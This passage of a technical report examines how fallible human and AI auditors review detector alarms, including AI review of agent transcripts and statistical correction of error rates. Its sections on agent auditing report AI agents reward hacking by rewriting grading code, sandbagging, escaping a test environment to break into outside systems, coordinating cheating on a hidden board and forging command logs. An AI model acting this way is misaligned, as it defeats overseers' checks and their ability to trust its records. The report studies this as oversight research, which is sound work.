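The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

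| Kind of help | Overall accuracy without help | Overall accuracy with help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller tasks from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With AI help, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors, but their accuracy rose by 7 to 12 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, so overall accuracy barely changed. When the groups reviewed detailed plans for an agent's actions, they missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's. The groups with help raised fewer false alarms on the safe plans.

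People still followed the model's mistakes when it offered them several answers. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one collection and 16% in another. Gemini's method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but in one collection it filled in 96% of the smaller tasks itself.

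The study did not separate the effect of the help from other differences between the groups, so the help may not explain the whole change. The researchers also chose questions that were hard for models, and the participants were not specialists. Even so, the results suggest that a detector's owner should measure how often reviewers correct its errors, because the reviewers' overall accuracy can stay the same while that rate falls.

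The kind of help AI gives may matter. CriticGPT pointed to possible errors, whereas the models in this study mostly supplied answers. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice.

### AI review of agent transcripts

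AI auditing is cheaper and faster than human review, as the Tencent audits showed, so it can cover material that nobody would otherwise read. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, used AI to search for cheating in its model evaluations because its staff could not have read every transcript.

AI checkers are also improving quickly. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models find errors in policy research papers. The share of errors found rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months, and the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The 99% figure is for one model on papers with a single error, and the researchers measured precision with a different model.

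AI agents produce a large volume of transcripts, and misconduct in them is rare. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used a collection of these transcripts from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR's human reviewers had labelled transcripts for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score on its task, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote a function that it shared with the grading program so that every answer would count as correct.

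Hall and Thompson tested five models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson call the models auditors, but here the models act as detectors. Each one examines every transcript and raises the alarms, and someone still has to find out which alarms are false.

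OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* projects 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If the detector catches 98% of misconduct and has a false positive rate of 5%, that ratio implies a base rate of about 3.3%.

Precision would be lower if misconduct were less common. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of two other kinds of misconduct, evading monitoring and overstating success, in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions each. At a base rate of 2%, the same detector would produce these alarms in 100,000 sessions:

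| Type of misconduct | Share caught | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 98% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| Sandbagging | 80% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |

More than 70% of the alarms would be false, but a person checking the reward-hacking alarms would have to read only about 7% of the sessions. The false alarms would be a heavy burden for a company that had planned to check every alarm, but a company that could otherwise read only 1% of its transcripts would find far more misconduct by using the alarms.

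Hall and Thompson conclude that these models are unsuitable for tasks that require catching nearly every case, because catching the last few produces too many false alarms. They find the models much more useful for estimating how common misconduct is. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in most of the language models it tested as monitors.

The detection rates also depend on human judgement, because they measure agreement with METR's reviewers. If a reviewer missed a subtle case of cheating, a model that found it would appear to have raised a false alarm. Researchers typically created the sandbagging cases by telling models to do badly and then removing those instructions from the transcript. Agents that sandbag without being told to may be harder to catch.

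### METR's investigation with AI analysts

METR had to rely on AI analysts in August 2026, when it and Redwood Research investigated a hacking incident. Agents in OpenAI's internal security tests had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and worked together on ways to cheat in the test.

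The agents produced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The AI analysis cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript, but it was the only practical way to finish within weeks.

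METR warned that its analysis agents were "often-unreliable" and might have made errors that the team had not caught. It also warned that the team's own impressions could reflect the agents' biases, and that the method would not have been reliable if the agents had set out to deceive. METR found that its analyst GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident.

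The news site Semafor describes one such failure, in which an AI analyst did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen login details as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack. The second review made the account less accurate because it relied on the same misleading transcript.

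Anthropic used AI to look for incidents in more than 140,000 transcripts. According to *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026), a commentary on the company's report, the AI reviewer flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the reviewer believed it. Radiologists made a comparable mistake when they saw a wrong AI result. Hiding the first opinion until the auditor has judged the evidence may therefore help both people and AI.

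*How good are slop vestigators* tested models on investigating an incident of this kind. Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, where the score mostly reflected how many findings a model recovered. In some runs, a weaker model took over because Opus 5 refused part of the task. A reader pointed out in a comment that the models received a fixed set of data, whereas METR's investigators also had to notice that logs were missing, ask for more and decide which logs to trust.

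### Consistency, context and accountability

Human reviewers differ widely. In the breast study, the radiologists who read first wrongly flagged 15.5% of healthy breasts on average, but the one most reluctant to raise alarms flagged only 3.2%. An owner can run an AI auditor many times from the same starting point, which *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents as an advantage over scarce human experts of varying skill. But a consistent auditor can still be wrong, because every copy of a model may misread the same kind of case, whereas several radiologists might disagree and so reveal the error.

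People and AI models also tend to make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of Sonnet and Gemini. A person may therefore add more to a model's audit than a second model of similar accuracy would, at least if the person judges the case without AI help.

Part of the reason may be that people and AI notice different evidence. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with a team of AI agents to study materials. The agents usually found problems by reading code and logs. They caught two of the scientist's mistakes, a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. The scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data.

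Human review can also be a legal requirement. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this and related rules into questions for companies, such as how they record each decision to override the system. A reviewer's name on a decision identifies who was responsible for it, but that person may not have examined the evidence.

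Keeping a record of an AI's results can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with them. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists agreed with 86.0% of the planted false alarms when researchers told them the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and with 80.5% when told it would be deleted. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists see agreeing with a recorded AI result as legally safer.

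*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving reviewers clear authority to override a system, protecting their careers if this slows the work down, and training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Reviewers can also be wrong to override a system. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes reviewers who dismissed automated warnings about flawed AI training environments as false positives, which left the environments in use. An employer that rewards only speed may encourage reviewers both to accept false alarms and to dismiss real ones, because either can be quicker than investigating.

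### Who audits the auditor?

A common objection to AI auditing is that it only moves the problem to another model. The argument runs as follows:

1. The detector makes mistakes, so an owner should not trust its alarms until something has checked them.
2. The auditor that checks them also makes mistakes, so its verdicts need checking for the same reason.
3. Any person or model that checks the auditor makes mistakes too.
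4. The owner therefore needs an endless series of checks before trusting any alarm.

The first three premises are true of human auditors as well as AI ones, so replacing the AI with a person does not answer the objection. But the conclusion follows only if an owner has to check every verdict before relying on any of them. Most owners need to know how often the auditor is wrong, and they can learn that without checking every verdict.

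Suppose an auditor dismisses 100,000 alarms, and people thoroughly investigate 300 of them chosen at random. If none of the 300 was a true alarm, the rate of wrong dismissals is probably below 1% (the next section explains the formula). The owner does not need to know how the auditor works or trust its self-reports. The sample does not have to grow with the number of alarms, so people can supervise far more verdicts than they could read.

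An error rate below 1% could still mean the auditor dismissed hundreds of true alarms, and the sample does not show which ones. The result also applies only to the kinds of alarm the owner sampled. An update to the detector or a new group of patients could change the rate.

The people who check the sample can also be wrong. If they see the auditor's verdict first, they may copy its mistakes, and the auditor will seem more accurate than it is. Checking 300 alarms takes much less work than checking 100,000, so the owner can have two experts judge each one separately without seeing the verdict. Where possible, the owner should use a test or an outcome instead of anyone's opinion. The breast study used biopsies and follow-up, and a software company can try to reproduce a flaw.

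Sampling is less reliable when the system under review can hide evidence. Using an economic model, Gans and Holden (2026) found in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent cannot learn in advance which cases will be audited. If the agent can erase evidence, the owner has to make misconduct less rewarding or harder to hide. They cite the Hugging Face incident, in which some agents found ways to make a command log show actions they had not taken. A person checking a random sample of such logs could find nothing wrong.

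### Dividing the work between people and AI

An owner can let AI dismiss only the clearest false alarms and send the rest to people. In the running example, an auditor with independent errors rejects 4,500 of the 5,850 alarms, and 45 of those are true. Suppose it is very confident about 3,000 of its rejections, and only 10 of these are true alarms. If a person needs ten minutes per alarm, the choices compare as follows:

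| Policy | Alarms people read | Hours of reading | True alarms dismissed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 5,850 | 975 | 0 |
| AI dismisses clear cases only | 2,850 | 475 | 10 |
| AI dismisses everything it rejects | 1,350 | 225 | 45 |

At the earlier breast-cancer ratio, one wrong dismissal does as much harm as handling 162 false alarms. Dismissing all 4,500 rejected alarms therefore did more harm than good, but dismissing only the 3,000 clear ones is worthwhile. It removes 2,990 false alarms, and the 10 wrong dismissals do as much harm as handling 1,620 false alarms. Dismissing the other 1,500 would remove 1,465 false alarms, but the 35 wrong dismissals would do as much harm as handling 5,670.

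Shi and colleagues warn that any system that sends cases to people based on confidence runs the risk that nobody sees the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. The owner should therefore add a random sample of the clear cases to the reviewers' work. Checking 300 of them would take 50 hours, and the reviewers' total reading would still be little more than half of the original amount.

#### Sending disputed cases to people

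Another approach is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, then ask a second person to settle disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues cite ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. This halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but disagreements rose by 38%. In MASAI, another trial they cite, the programme allocated readings based on AI's assessment of each woman's risk. This roughly halved the workload without increasing recalls.

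Shi and colleagues tried to use measures of confidence to choose between human and AI answers. Across 260 combinations of data, models and measures, the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 percentage points lower than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. Confidence did not identify enough of the cases where people were right and the model was wrong. When the two disagree, an owner may do better to have someone investigate and collect new evidence than to compare how confident each side was.

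#### Showing experts only what a validator passes

Expert time is especially scarce in mathematics, where AI can produce proofs much faster than people can check them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed a filter to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping rejections of valid ones below a fixed limit. In this report's terms, a proposed solution corresponds to an alarm, and a valid solution to a true alarm.

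The amount of expert work follows from the earlier quantities. If a share *p* of alarms is true, and the auditor passes a share *t* of true alarms and *k* of false ones, then

alarms read per true alarm kept = 1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*k* / *t*)

In the running example, people read 6.5 alarms for each true one without an audit and about 1.6 with an auditor whose errors are independent.

The method of Nie and colleagues, OSVerify, separates finding possible errors from judging them:

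1. A language model, the proposer, divides the solution into smaller and smaller parts.
2. It examines the whole solution and each part, and lists anything that might be wrong.
3. A validator receives one suspected error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution invalid. It does this several times for each error.
4. If the validator calls any one error serious often enough, the system rejects the solution. Experts see the rest.

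The reasoning is that checking a specific criticism is easier than searching a long proof for mistakes. On research-level problems, the AUC was 0.90 when a model judged individual errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. These are the shares of invalid solutions rejected by one model when the researchers allowed it to reject up to 5% of valid ones:

| Method | Competition problems | Research-level problems |
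|---|---|---|
| Voting on the whole solution | 38% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 62% |

Across all tests, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read by an average of 46% compared with voting, and training the validator raised this reduction to 57%. Asking for more votes on the whole solution eventually stopped helping. The researchers chose the thresholds to meet the 5% limit on wrong rejections using the test problems themselves, so a new user would need labelled examples to set them. When they allowed no wrong rejections, the untrained system with this model could not reject any of the invalid competition solutions.

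OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the team examined, and it helped another AI system prove three open conjectures. Experts confirmed the proofs. Here, AI does the long search for errors, and people judge the few solutions that pass. But experts never see a valid solution that the validator rejects, so the owner should also have them check a random sample of the rejections.

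### When a cancelled alarm still brings the police

A correct verdict helps only if it reaches the people acting on the alarm. On 20 October 2025, an AI system that searches security-camera images for guns raised an alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside the school. The school district's security staff reviewed the alarm, saw that there was no gun and cancelled it.

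The principal had also received the alarm and, not realising that the security staff had cancelled it, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Armed officers handcuffed the student, searched him and found no weapon. Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had worked as intended, because the system had flagged a possible threat for people to check.

By the measures in this section, the human audit succeeded because the reviewers caught the false alarm quickly. The failure came afterwards, when people responded differently to the alarm and the cancellation, so replacing the reviewers with a faster or more accurate AI auditor would not have prevented it. A school could hold back an alarm until someone has reviewed it, but this would delay the response to a real gun. If the school sends the alarm immediately, it needs to send any cancellation to the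 same people, confirm that they have seen it and make clear who can call off the police.

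## Estimating error rates and finding patterns with a fallible auditor

The owner of a detector can estimate how often it is wrong without having people check every case. The quality of the estimate depends on which cases people check and how the owner accounts for the auditor's mistakes. Audit verdicts can also help explain why the detector raises false alarms, although some convincing patterns are due to chance.

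### Why auditing alarms does not measure sensitivity

Suppose two detectors each raise 5,850 alarms, of which 900 are true. One misses 100 real positives and the other misses 900, so their sensitivities are 90% and 50%. An audit of the alarms would find a precision of 15.4% for both and would not reveal the difference in sensitivity. Statisticians call this problem partial verification, because only cases with a certain test result receive a correct label.

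To measure sensitivity, people have to check cases that raised no alarm, which takes many labels when positives are rare. In the running example, the 100 missed cases are among 94,150 unflagged ones. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases contains about one missed case on average and has a 35% chance of containing none. If people find exactly one, the best estimate is 94 missed cases and a sensitivity of 91%. But the true number of missed cases could plausibly be from 2 to 525, which puts sensitivity between 63% and almost 100%.

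An auditor can make the search for missed cases more efficient. If the example auditor examines all the unflagged cases, it gives a positive verdict on 95 of the missed cases and 9,405 harmless ones. A random sample of 1,000 from this group would contain about ten missed cases, compared with about one in a sample of 1,000 from all the unflagged cases. People still have to sample the other 84,650 cases, because they include any that both models missed. If people check 1,000 of those and find no missed cases, about 250 could still remain.

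That limit follows from a short calculation. If a share *x* of the cases are real positives, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *x* gives approximately

*x* = 3 / *n*

With *n* = 300, this gives the previous section's limit of 1% for the share of dismissals that are wrong. The share of true alarms that are dismissed can be higher. It is 5% in the running example, where 1% of dismissals are wrong.

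### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

The example auditor rejects 4,455 false alarms and 45 true ones, or 76.9% of all alarms, but 84.6% are actually false. Its estimate is too low because it accepts 495 false alarms and wrongly rejects only 45 true ones.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for errors of this kind in 1978. Let *F* be the share of alarms that are really false, *c* the share of false alarms that the auditor catches and *d* the share of true alarms that it wrongly dismisses. Its rejections come from both groups:

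share rejected = *c* × *F* + *d* × (1 − *F*)

Solving for *F* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

*F* = (share rejected − *d*) / (*c* − *d*)

With *c* = 0.90 and *d* = 0.05, this is (0.769 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.846, the true figure. The correction recovers the overall share of false alarms but does not identify the 495 that the auditor kept.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the formula can fail. If *c* equals *d*, the auditor rejects true and false alarms equally often, so its rejection rate is the same whatever share of alarms is false, and the formula divides by zero. The formula can also give an impossible answer. If the example auditor rejected 93% of alarms, the formula would put the share of false alarms at 104%. Unless chance explains the excess, at least one of the assumed error rates must be wrong for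 these alarms.

To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of alarms without seeing the auditor's verdicts. In that sample, *c* is the share of false alarms that the auditor rejected, and *d* is the share of true alarms that it rejected. The sample has to consist of the detector's own alarms, because the auditor may do much better on ordinary cases. Suppose the auditor repeats half of the detector's false alarms, as in one row of the earlier table, so that it rejects only 38.8% of all alarms. An owner who set *c* to the 90% measured on ordinary harmless cases would calculate that 40% of the alarms are false, which is less than half the true share.

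A small sample can also make the corrected figure nearly useless. Edwards and colleagues applied the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. In an earlier study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected share of women with HIV was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from having only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study, since one more or one fewer false positive would have changed the result substantially.

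A standard error this large would also make the usual confidence interval extend below zero here. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen originally proposed performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Newer versions reduce the problem by adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count before calculating the interval.

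### Combining human labels with many audit verdicts

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed another way to combine a small number of correct labels with a large number of model predictions. Their method makes no assumptions about how the model works, and more accurate predictions give narrower confidence intervals. For false alarms, the simplest version is

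*F* = share rejected among all alarms + (share really false in the sample − share rejected in the sample)

Suppose people label a random sample of 300 alarms and find that 264, or 88%, are false. The auditor rejects 240 of the same 300, or 80%, but only 76.9% of all alarms, so the sample probably contains a higher share of false alarms than the full set. The corrected estimate is 76.9% + (88% − 80%) = 84.9%, which is closer to the truth than the 88% from human labels alone.

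A refinement gives the auditor a weight *λ*:

*F* = share really false in the sample + *λ* × (share rejected among all alarms − share rejected in the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the simple version, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the auditor. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, even if the predictions are biased, and a suitable *λ* makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. In the running example, the best *λ* is about 0.62.

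The next table shows the approximate margin of error, in percentage points, for the estimated share of alarms that are false. These figures apply when people label a random sample of alarms and the auditor judges far more alarms than people do.

| Alarms that people label | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±7.1 | ±6.7 | ±4.8 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±3.8 | ±2.8 |
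| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±1.5 |

Prediction-powered inference with the auditor and 300 human labels is about as accurate as using 640 human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimate hardly improves on human labels alone, because it has to estimate both of the auditor's error rates from the same small sample.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate is worth using. They studied language models that judge whether another model's answers are correct, which is much like auditing. By their formula, an auditor that is right 90% of the time on both true and false alarms gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only if between 17% and 83% of alarms are false. At 95% accuracy, the range widens to 6%–94%. On a public collection of human votes on chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested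 was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier collection.

Even so, correcting the auditor's figure is much better than reporting it unchanged. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that confidence intervals based on the judge's raw figure almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On the real chatbot votes, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

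#### When old labels still apply

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is that the labelled alarms do not need the same mix of true and false alarms as the new ones. If a labelled collection contains equal numbers of each, the example auditor rejects 47.5% of it, 2.5 points less than the 50% that are false. The simple prediction-powered formula would add those 2.5 points to 76.9% and give 79.4%, which is too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 84.6%, because it uses only the auditor's error rates. Lee and colleagues found the same difference in simulations.

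This advantage disappears if the auditor's error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. The formula divides by *c* − *d*, known as Youden's *J*, so a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the error rates. *J* is 0.85 for the example auditor and zero for one that guesses.

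On biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Reusing error rates across the two sets of answers led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. In Fiedler's simulations, reuse sometimes gave a more biased comparison than no correction. Prediction-powered estimates were more reliable, partly because they used labels for the models being compared.

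An owner who compares two detectors, two versions of one detector, or two groups of cases should therefore label some alarms from each. Suppose 84.6% of alarms are false at each of two hospitals, but the auditor catches 90% of the false alarms at one and 60% at the other. The auditor would reject 76.9% of alarms at the first hospital and 51.5% at the second, so the detector would wrongly appear much worse at the first.

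### Which measures describe an auditor well

Accuracy is a poor measure when most alarms are false. These are three auditors for the running example:

| Auditor | Accuracy | False alarms removed | True alarms dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every alarm | 84.6% | 4,950 | 900 |
| Rejects nearly all alarms | 91.5% | 4,900 | 450 |
| Example auditor | 90.8% | 4,455 | 45 |

The second auditor has the highest accuracy even though it dismisses half of the true alarms. Accuracy weights both kinds of mistake equally, so removing 445 more false alarms slightly outweighs dismissing 405 more true ones.

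A more useful measure is the share of false alarms an auditor removes when its threshold is set to wrongly dismiss no more than a fixed share of true alarms, such as 5%. Measuring this requires enough true alarms to estimate the rate of wrong dismissals. In the running example, a random sample of 300 alarms contains only about 46 true ones. If the auditor dismisses two of them, the actual rate of wrong dismissals could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

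#### Repair and damage rates

If a rejected prediction leads to another attempt, the auditor's value also depends on whether that attempt succeeds. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, describes this with two rates. The repair rate *R* is the share of flagged wrong answers that the second attempt corrects, and the damage rate *D* is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils. If a share *π* of the flagged answers are wrong, a second attempt raises the number of right answers only when

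*π* > *D* / (*R* + *D*)

Hegde tested this on 1,319 school mathematics problems with an old, weak language model that solved 28% of them on its first attempt. An error predictor flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong (a precision of 87.6%). On its second attempt, the model corrected only 58 of the wrong answers and changed 50 of the 67 right ones to wrong ones. The net gain was only eight answers because the predictor's precision was barely above the 85.9% needed to break even.

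Hegde estimates that a perfect error predictor that flagged the same number of answers would have gained about 66. Doubling the repair rate would have gained about as many. A current model would probably have very different rates, but the formula applies to any model.

For a yes-or-no detector, dismissing an alarm changes the answer from positive to negative, which corrects every false alarm and makes every true one wrong. Both rates are then 100%, so dismissal reduces total errors when more than half of the rejected alarms are false. The rates are different when a person reviews the alarms. In the breast-screening study, second readers corrected 49% of the first reader's false alarms and wrongly dismissed 4% of the true ones, so their review reduced total errors as long as more than about 8% of the alarms were false. If a missed cancer counts as much as 162 false alarms, this threshold rises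 to about 93%.

#### When high agreement is misleading

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) audited detectors that label the behaviour of AI agents. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. One detector looked for signs that an agent had checked the calculator's answer, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 records (82.7%).

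This seems good until one considers that the reviewer had found no check in 75 of the 81 records. A detector that never reported a check would have agreed on 92.6%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for this, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 75.8%, so kappa is only 0.29 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The counts imply that the detector reported a check in 16 records and was right about 4 of them, a precision of 25%.

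The reviewer had chosen the records and could see the detector's labels, so Adeniji and colleagues also asked two other people to label 40 random records without seeing any labels. Kappa was 0.28 and −0.18 between the detector and these two people, and only 0.29 between the two people. Their low agreement with each other suggests that the question was unclear. If people cannot agree on what counts as a check, neither the Rogan–Gladen formula nor prediction-powered inference can recover a true rate, because both treat the human labels as correct.

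### From single errors to patterns

The same audit revealed the cause of most of the detector's mistakes. Twelve of its 14 disagreements with the reviewer occurred because the detector counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when an agent was stuck in a loop and not questioning the result. In the other two, an agent explained why the calculator was wrong but did not use it again, so the detector missed the check.

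Finding a cause that errors share is more useful than listing the errors, because the owner may be able to correct them with a single fix. Adeniji and colleagues showed this with another detector, which judged whether a wrong number from the calculator had affected an agent's later work. Their review revealed several gaps in the detector's rules, so they revised it. For one model, the number of wrong results the detector could not classify fell from 56 to 6 out of 155. The revised detector also agreed perfectly with the reviewer on 19 records, but this probably overstates its accuracy because those records had guided the revision.

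#### Separating real patterns from chance

An owner who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. Suppose the owner tests 41 properties, such as a patient's age group or the type of scanner, and none of them is related to false alarms. If the tests are independent and each uses the usual 5% significance level, there is an 88% chance that at least one property will appear significant.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, designed a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. They tested it on a language model's wrong answers, but an owner could apply it to false alarms in the same way:

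1. The owner lists yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, and splits the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, the owner compares the error rate of discovery cases that have it with the error rate of those that do not.
3. The owner shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the cases to create decoys. Any difference in error rates for a decoy is due to chance.
4. The decoys show how many properties would pass a given threshold by chance. The owner chooses the lowest threshold at which chance would account for an estimated 10% or less of the properties that pass.
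5. A pattern counts as confirmed only if the holdout cases show a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

Suppose the owner has 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 6 of the properties and 10 of the decoys pass a threshold. Since 5% of the decoys pass, about 0.5 of the 10 properties would pass by chance. That is about 8% of the 6 that passed, so the threshold is acceptable.

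Repantis and colleagues first used a test in which they knew the main cause of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions about linked tables, some of which required three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. Its error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five were versions of this cause, so a count of confirmed patterns can exaggerate the number of separate problems.

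JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public collections of questions. In one collection, a standard search tool found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, which an owner might have taken for real weaknesses. In a separate analysis of that collection, one property passed the decoy test with a difference of 36 percentage points, but this fell to 5 points in the holdout set.

Finding no patterns is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of the same sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points, depending on the sample, for JANUS to have about an 80% chance of confirming it. An owner with 100 or 200 labelled alarms can therefore expect to find only the most obvious causes.

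The decoys offered no clear advantage over established methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, confirmed the same six patterns in the first test with the same 10% limit and holdout check. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove all real patterns, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in up to 8.5% of trials, compared with at most 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's highest rate to 3.7%. An owner can use the standard correction if a separate set of alarms is available to confirm the results.

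### Turning a pattern into a rule

An owner who knows why some false alarms occur may be able to change the detector so that it no longer raises them. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) did this for the static analyser CodeQL in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*. They ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java programs, took the ten rules that raised the most false alarms and reviewed 50 false alarms from each.

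They attributed 37% of the 500 false alarms mainly to checks or other limits in the program that CodeQL had missed. Another 29% were in code that attackers could not normally reach, such as tests, and 28% involved data or actions that CodeQL had wrongly treated as open to an attacker. The causes differed greatly between rules. For one rule, a single cause explained 48 of the 50 false alarms, while for another the most common cause explained only 13.

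Sajadi and colleagues then added exceptions to the rules for each cause. The refined rules removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms, or 82%, but only 15.8% of false alarms in the full dataset. (CodeQL can report several paths through a program for one alarm, and these figures count each path separately.)

Some exceptions worked much better than others on new alarms. The middle column below shows the false alarms that each exception was designed to remove and did remove, as a share of all reviewed false alarms from the same rules. This makes it roughly comparable with the last column.

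| Reason the alarm was false | Removed from reviewed alarms | Removed from full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Only authorised users could perform the action | 28% | 2.7% |
| The program had already checked or cleaned the data | 24% | 1.6% |
| The program always released a lock that seemed to stay closed | 40% | 49% |
| The user's request affected only which code ran next | 64% | 54% |

The exception for locks relies on a structure that looks much the same in any Java program, but the exception for authorised users names particular functions that the researchers had reviewed, so it rarely matches anything in other projects. Testing an exception only on the alarms it was based on would hide this difference, just as testing an error predictor on its training data overstates its accuracy.

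The researchers also tested whether coding agents could adapt the exceptions to a new project. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each received 50 false alarms from outside the reviewed set and had to rewrite the relevant rule. Each succeeded on 14 from scratch. With the researchers' exceptions as templates, Codex succeeded on 28 and Claude Code on 31.

The refined rules kept 49 of the 56 known true alarms and removed about 450 false alarms for each true one they lost. But the 56 true alarms came from only 7 vulnerabilities and 2 of the 10 rules, so the study provides almost no evidence of how many real flaws the other exceptions might hide. CodeQL had also missed 74 of the 81 known vulnerabilities that these rules could have detected, and adding exceptions cannot recover any of them.

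### Exceptions that nobody removes

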